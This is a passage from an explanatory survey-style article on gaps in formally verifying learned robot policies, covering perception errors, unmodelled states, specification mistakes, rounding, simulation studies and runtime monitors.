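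Seshia and colleagues recommend including uncertainty in the model when its probabilities are estimated from data. A *convex MDP* does this by allowing a range of values for the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a person steps in front of a delivery robot on 0.5% to 2% of its crossings. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 crossings is between 22% and 64%, and a cautious verifier uses 64%. This method accounts for poor estimates of the probabilities, but not for variables missing from the model.

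### Perception

A policy acts on sensor readings, but many of the models in earlier sections give it the robot's true state. Network verifiers often allow for sensor error by checking every input close to a particular reading. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot with a laser scanner must never drive forwards when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly wrong. A proof of this property would not cover a beam that passes through a glass door 2 m away and gives a reading of 8 m.

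Cameras are harder because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a person. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest writing the specification for the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This specification is easy to write in logic, but proving that the vehicle meets it still requires a description of the images the camera could produce in each situation, so much of the difficulty moves to the environment model.

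Engineers can at least search for failures. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 method for driving systems that alternates between searching for failures of the control software, using a simplified model of perception, and searching for real errors in the perception network, which it uses to improve that model. The method can't show that no failures remain.

Treating perception errors as independent is also risky. If a detector misses a person in 1% of camera frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames is $10^{-20}$. But if the detector misses someone in dark clothing at night, it will probably miss them in the next frame too. Many learning algorithms assume independent and identically distributed data, an assumption that van Wesel and Goodloe call always invalid to some degree.

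### States missing from the model

The Markov chain for the grid-crossing agent left out the adversary's position, and the quadrotor model left out the sideways motion that mattered near the fan. A model can also leave out the policy's memory. Recurrent neural networks have a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that carries information from one step to the next. Suppose a robot drives slowly for ten seconds after it last saw a person, and fast otherwise. Its speed in an empty corridor then depends on what it saw earlier, but a verifier that always starts with an empty memory checks only the fast driving.

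Marzari and colleagues define a violation for such a policy as

$$\exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^* : f(h,o) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

where $f$ is the policy, $o$ is the current observation, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of unsafe outputs, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ contains every hidden state that the robot could really reach. The difficulty is finding $\mathcal{H}^*$. If the hidden state has 64 numbers, even rounding each one to "high" or "low" gives $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, combinations, and the robot may reach only a few of them. A verifier that includes them all may reject a safe policy because of memories the robot can never have.

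### A substitute for the running policy

Engineers sometimes verify something simpler than the policy network, such as a decision tree extracted from it with VIPER. If the tree matches the network on 99.9% of decisions and the robot makes ten decisions per second, the two differ about 36 times an hour. Those differences may occur in the most dangerous situations.

A proof about a substitute can apply to the deployed policy if the verifier also bounds the difference between them. Suppose the lane robot runs a network whose command is always within 0.05 m of $u=-0.5x$. The verifier can treat the difference as a disturbance. Each step halves the robot's distance from the centre and adds at most 0.05 m, so the robot stays in the lane and settles within about 0.1 m of the centre. Tools such as Sherlock and ReachNN replace networks with polynomials to calculate reachable sets more precisely.

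### Learning after the proof

Seshia and colleagues write that verification must either account for a learner's future changes or be repeated as the learner changes. Each update to the gearbox's table affects only one entry, but an update to a neural network can change the action in every state. One of the ACAS Xu proofs took 5.4 hours. If a robot updated its network every minute, its policy would change 324 times during a proof of that length.

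Freezing the policy avoids this problem, but the robot and its surroundings still change. Tyres wear down, batteries age and people move furniture, so engineers may have to check the environment model again.

### Incomplete specifications

A robot can satisfy its specification and still be useless. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return periodically to its charging station, a requirement it can meet by never leaving. They recommend combining such a specification with an ordinary reward, such as one for collecting objects, so that the robot has an incentive to leave the station.

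Other requirements are hard to state precisely. Van Wesel and Goodloe discuss the requirement that a learner "should not behave erratically", which is too vague to verify. They point out that a more exact requirement may no longer cover other unwanted behaviour. For example, a rule that a robot never changes its speed by more than 0.5 m/s per step would still let it alternate erratically between 0 and 0.5 m/s.

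A specification can also be the wrong way round. Marzari and colleagues define $\mathcal{Y}$ as the set of unsafe outputs, so any output in $\mathcal{Y}$ is a violation. In their obstacle example, however, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the safe outputs, which rate a turn above driving forwards. With these definitions, a verifier would report a violation if the robot turned away, and none if it always drove into the obstacle. Engineers can catch such mistakes by first running the verifier on simple policies known to be safe or unsafe.

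### Software and arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about a network as if it used exact numbers, but a computer rounds them. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to −100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged. The order of the additions can therefore affect the result:

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0$$

A neural network calculates many sums, and different processors may add the terms in different orders, so their rounding errors can differ. Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs about neural networks. These errors are usually small, so they matter most when a property holds by a tiny margin or two actions have nearly equal scores.

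Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit. If rounding changes a command by at most 0.001, proving that the exact command stays below 0.599 ensures that the computed command stays below 0.6.

Programming mistakes can also make the robot differ from its model, for example when engineers translate verified monitors by hand, as Fulton and Platzer did.

### What simplified models can reveal

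Studies of software bugs provide some evidence about how realistic a model needs to be. In *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017), Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues analysed 33 bugs from the development history of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one, which involved mechanical vibration, needed a high-fidelity simulator to reproduce.

The same French laboratory later compared simulated and field tests of an agricultural robot called Oz. Although the simulator's physics was crude, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues used it to find most of the software problems that had appeared in the field, including one that had caused most failures. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, the simulation also exposed a problem that the manufacturer confirmed. But some simulated failures could not have happened on the real robot.

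A larger study, *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018), had a similar result. It examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot, autopilot software installed in over a million vehicles. Only ten of the bugs required specific physical hardware, and most did not depend on the surroundings or on several events happening at once. The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be difficult to reproduce in simulation. Many of the bugs, however, appeared only with certain settings or types of input.

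These results are evidence that simplified models can help predict how robots fail. But the developers had already found and fixed all of these bugs, and other kinds may be harder to find. Timperley and colleagues also left out ArduPilot's submarine software because it had no simulator. Luckcuck and colleagues consider testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

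The three bug studies also did not examine learned policies. A learner can adapt to errors in its simulator. For example, if the simulated floor is too slippery, a robot may learn to slide around corners, which won't work on a real floor. Making the simulator more detailed may not solve this problem. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2023), which tested visual navigation with three kinds of robot in two simulators and the real world, argues that lower-fidelity simulation can improve performance on real robots.

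One bad run in a simulator is enough to reproduce a bug, but a proof is useful only if safe behaviour in the model always carries over to the robot. Ivanov and colleagues examined this more directly in 2020 by comparing a verified controller with a real racing car.

### How one broken assumption spreads

Several of these gaps can result from a single mistake. Van Wesel and Goodloe divide the assumptions behind a learning system into four layers:

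| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Learning converges, and the reward leads to good behaviour |
| Data | Similar inputs have similar outputs |
| Platform | Sensors work and are accurate to within 5% |
| Environment | Slopes are no steeper than 20% |

The assumptions in each layer can depend on those in all the layers below it. Van Wesel and Goodloe mention a sensor that is accurate only within a certain temperature range. If the engine-speed sensor in their gearbox is like this, cold weather during training could cause the following chain of failures:

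1. **Environment.** The temperature falls below the sensor's range.
2. **Platform.** The sensor reads 10% low, so it shows 6,000 rpm when the engine is running at 6,667 rpm.
3. **Data.** The learner records the wrong engine speeds, and a model estimated from these records contains the same error.
4. **Algorithm.** Q-learning converges, but to a policy that shifts up too late.

A model checker could prove that the modeled engine never exceeds 6,000 rpm even though the real engine does. Van Wesel and Goodloe's list of assumptions for the gearbox doesn't limit temperature, so a monitor based on the list would not check it.

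The requirement is also too loose in normal weather. A sensor that reads 5% low shows 6,000 rpm at a true speed of 6,316 rpm. To guarantee the limit, the controller has to keep the readings below 5,700 rpm.

Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that sensor noise during training can affect everything the learner does later, whereas a bad reading after training may affect only one decision. In their hierarchy, the data depend on the environment and the platform. For reinforcement learning, the hierarchy should also include the data's dependence on the learner's policy. For example, a gearbox that always shifts up at 3,000 rpm collects no data about higher engine speeds, so its model is least reliable near the 6,000 rpm limit.

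### What each method left unproved

The methods in earlier sections depend on different assumptions:

| Method | What it proved | What it assumed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking a learned policy | The probability that one fixed policy reaches a bad state | Correct states and transition probabilities | Missing states, poor estimates and later learning |
| Temporal-logic rewards | Learning converges to a policy that is most likely to satisfy the formula | A finite MDP, a suitable reward and unlimited experience | Policies from limited training or with neural networks |
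| Shields | The learner can't violate a safety specification, or can do so only with limited probability | A model that includes every relevant outcome, with correct probabilities if it uses them | Outcomes missing from the model and errors in perception |
| Theorem proving | The robot stays safe whichever permitted action it chooses | Correct equations, and limits on sensor and motor errors | Wrong equations or limits, and unverified code |
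| Safe sets | The robot can stay in the set despite disturbances | A correct bound on the disturbance | Wrong bounds, missing variables and numerical error |
| Network verification | Limits on single decisions, or on motion from given starting states | Correct input ranges, and a motion model for closed loops | Perception, long runs and rounding |

All six also depend on a correct specification. Combining methods helps most when their assumptions differ. If a shield and a model checker use the same wrong transition probabilities, both can fail in the same situation.

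### Whether monitors react in time

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the property, and have the robot check them as it runs. These assumptions should ideally be as weak as possible, so that they rarely fail. But the robot must be able to check them quickly, which may require stronger ones. For example, a robot may only need enough grip to stop before the next obstacle, but it can't measure its grip without braking. It can more easily check whether the floor is dry, but this assumption rules out wet floors where it could have stopped in time. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had found suitable assumptions only in simple cases.

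Van Wesel and Goodloe expect environmental assumptions to be the easiest to monitor, because robots can often measure them directly. Sensor faults are harder to detect. A monitor can check whether a reading is within its expected range, but it can't easily check whether readings are independent. There is also no simple way to measure convergence, because a fall in reward may only mean that the learner is adapting to new conditions.

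A monitor that checks the robot's actual behaviour can catch some failures that occur because engineers verified a substitute for the policy, because the policy kept learning after verification, or because of rounding. It can't detect violations of a requirement that engineers forgot to write. If it uses the same sensors as the policy, it will also miss any people or obstacles that those sensors fail to detect.

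The monitor must also leave the robot enough time to respond. In the braking example, ModelPlex's model monitor detected the weak brakes only when the robot needed twice the distance it had left. Reducing false alarms can cause further delay. Suppose a monitor checks ten readings per second, and 1% of normal readings look abnormal. If it raises an alarm for each one, it will raise about six false alarms a minute. If it waits for three in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise about one every 28 hours. But a real alarm will come 0.2 seconds later, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.4 m in that time.

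Van Wesel and Goodloe don't give a maximum detection time. Engineers can include the longest possible delay in the safety margin, just as the braking condition includes the time between control decisions, but this delay is difficult to establish for faults that develop gradually or become visible only when the robot brakes.

Manganaris and colleagues describe *predictive* monitors, which forecast the robot's behaviour to give an earlier warning. Some use learned models, which may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Other monitors check for known kinds of failure or situations unlike the training data. Researchers have used such monitors on real robots with one or two arms. A robot arm can often stop and wait for help, but a quadrotor can't switch off its motors in mid-air, so flying robots need a backup controller as well as a monitor.

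### Which gaps had narrowed by 2026

Engineers now have less need for simplified substitutes because verifiers can analyse many neural networks directly. Some newer tools also calculate the whole set of inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, while a probabilistic method, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers could use RF-ProVe's result to collect more training data or build a shield, but the shield would miss nearly a tenth of the unsafe inputs. The calculation also covers only single decisions.

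Progress on environment models has been more limited. Manganaris and colleagues describe ways to learn safe sets from experience instead of deriving them from equations, but these usually need a lot of simulated data. Other methods calculate probable reachable sets when the environment is uncertain, and researchers have used one for real-world navigation around people. But tools that track all possible states of a network-controlled robot over time still require very accurate models, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulations, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

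Marzari and colleagues likewise report that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. Only three of the 17 entries in their table of tools and papers deal with more than one decision, and researchers have no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues say that one advantage of certificates such as Lyapunov and barrier functions is that they don't need an explicit model of the system. Marzari and colleagues say in theirs that certificates rely on additional modelling assumptions. These descriptions can both be correct. Engineers can train a certificate on recorded runs without knowing the equations of motion, but to prove that it also holds between the recorded states, they need a model or a limit on how quickly the motion can change.

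Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept weaker guarantees in return for methods that handle larger systems and need fewer assumptions. This may be a good trade for robots in unpredictable places, as long as engineers state the assumptions along with the probability.

Marzari and colleagues argue that faster tools won't be enough, because researchers still have to decide whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or the policy across a range of possible environments. They also point out that current methods either miss rare failures over long periods or greatly overestimate them.

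Besides transformers, recent robot policies often use diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Many verifiers can't handle these models. Groups of robots are also difficult to verify because their actions affect one another. Two robots that each pass a check for avoiding stationary obstacles may still block each other when they meet in a narrow corridor.
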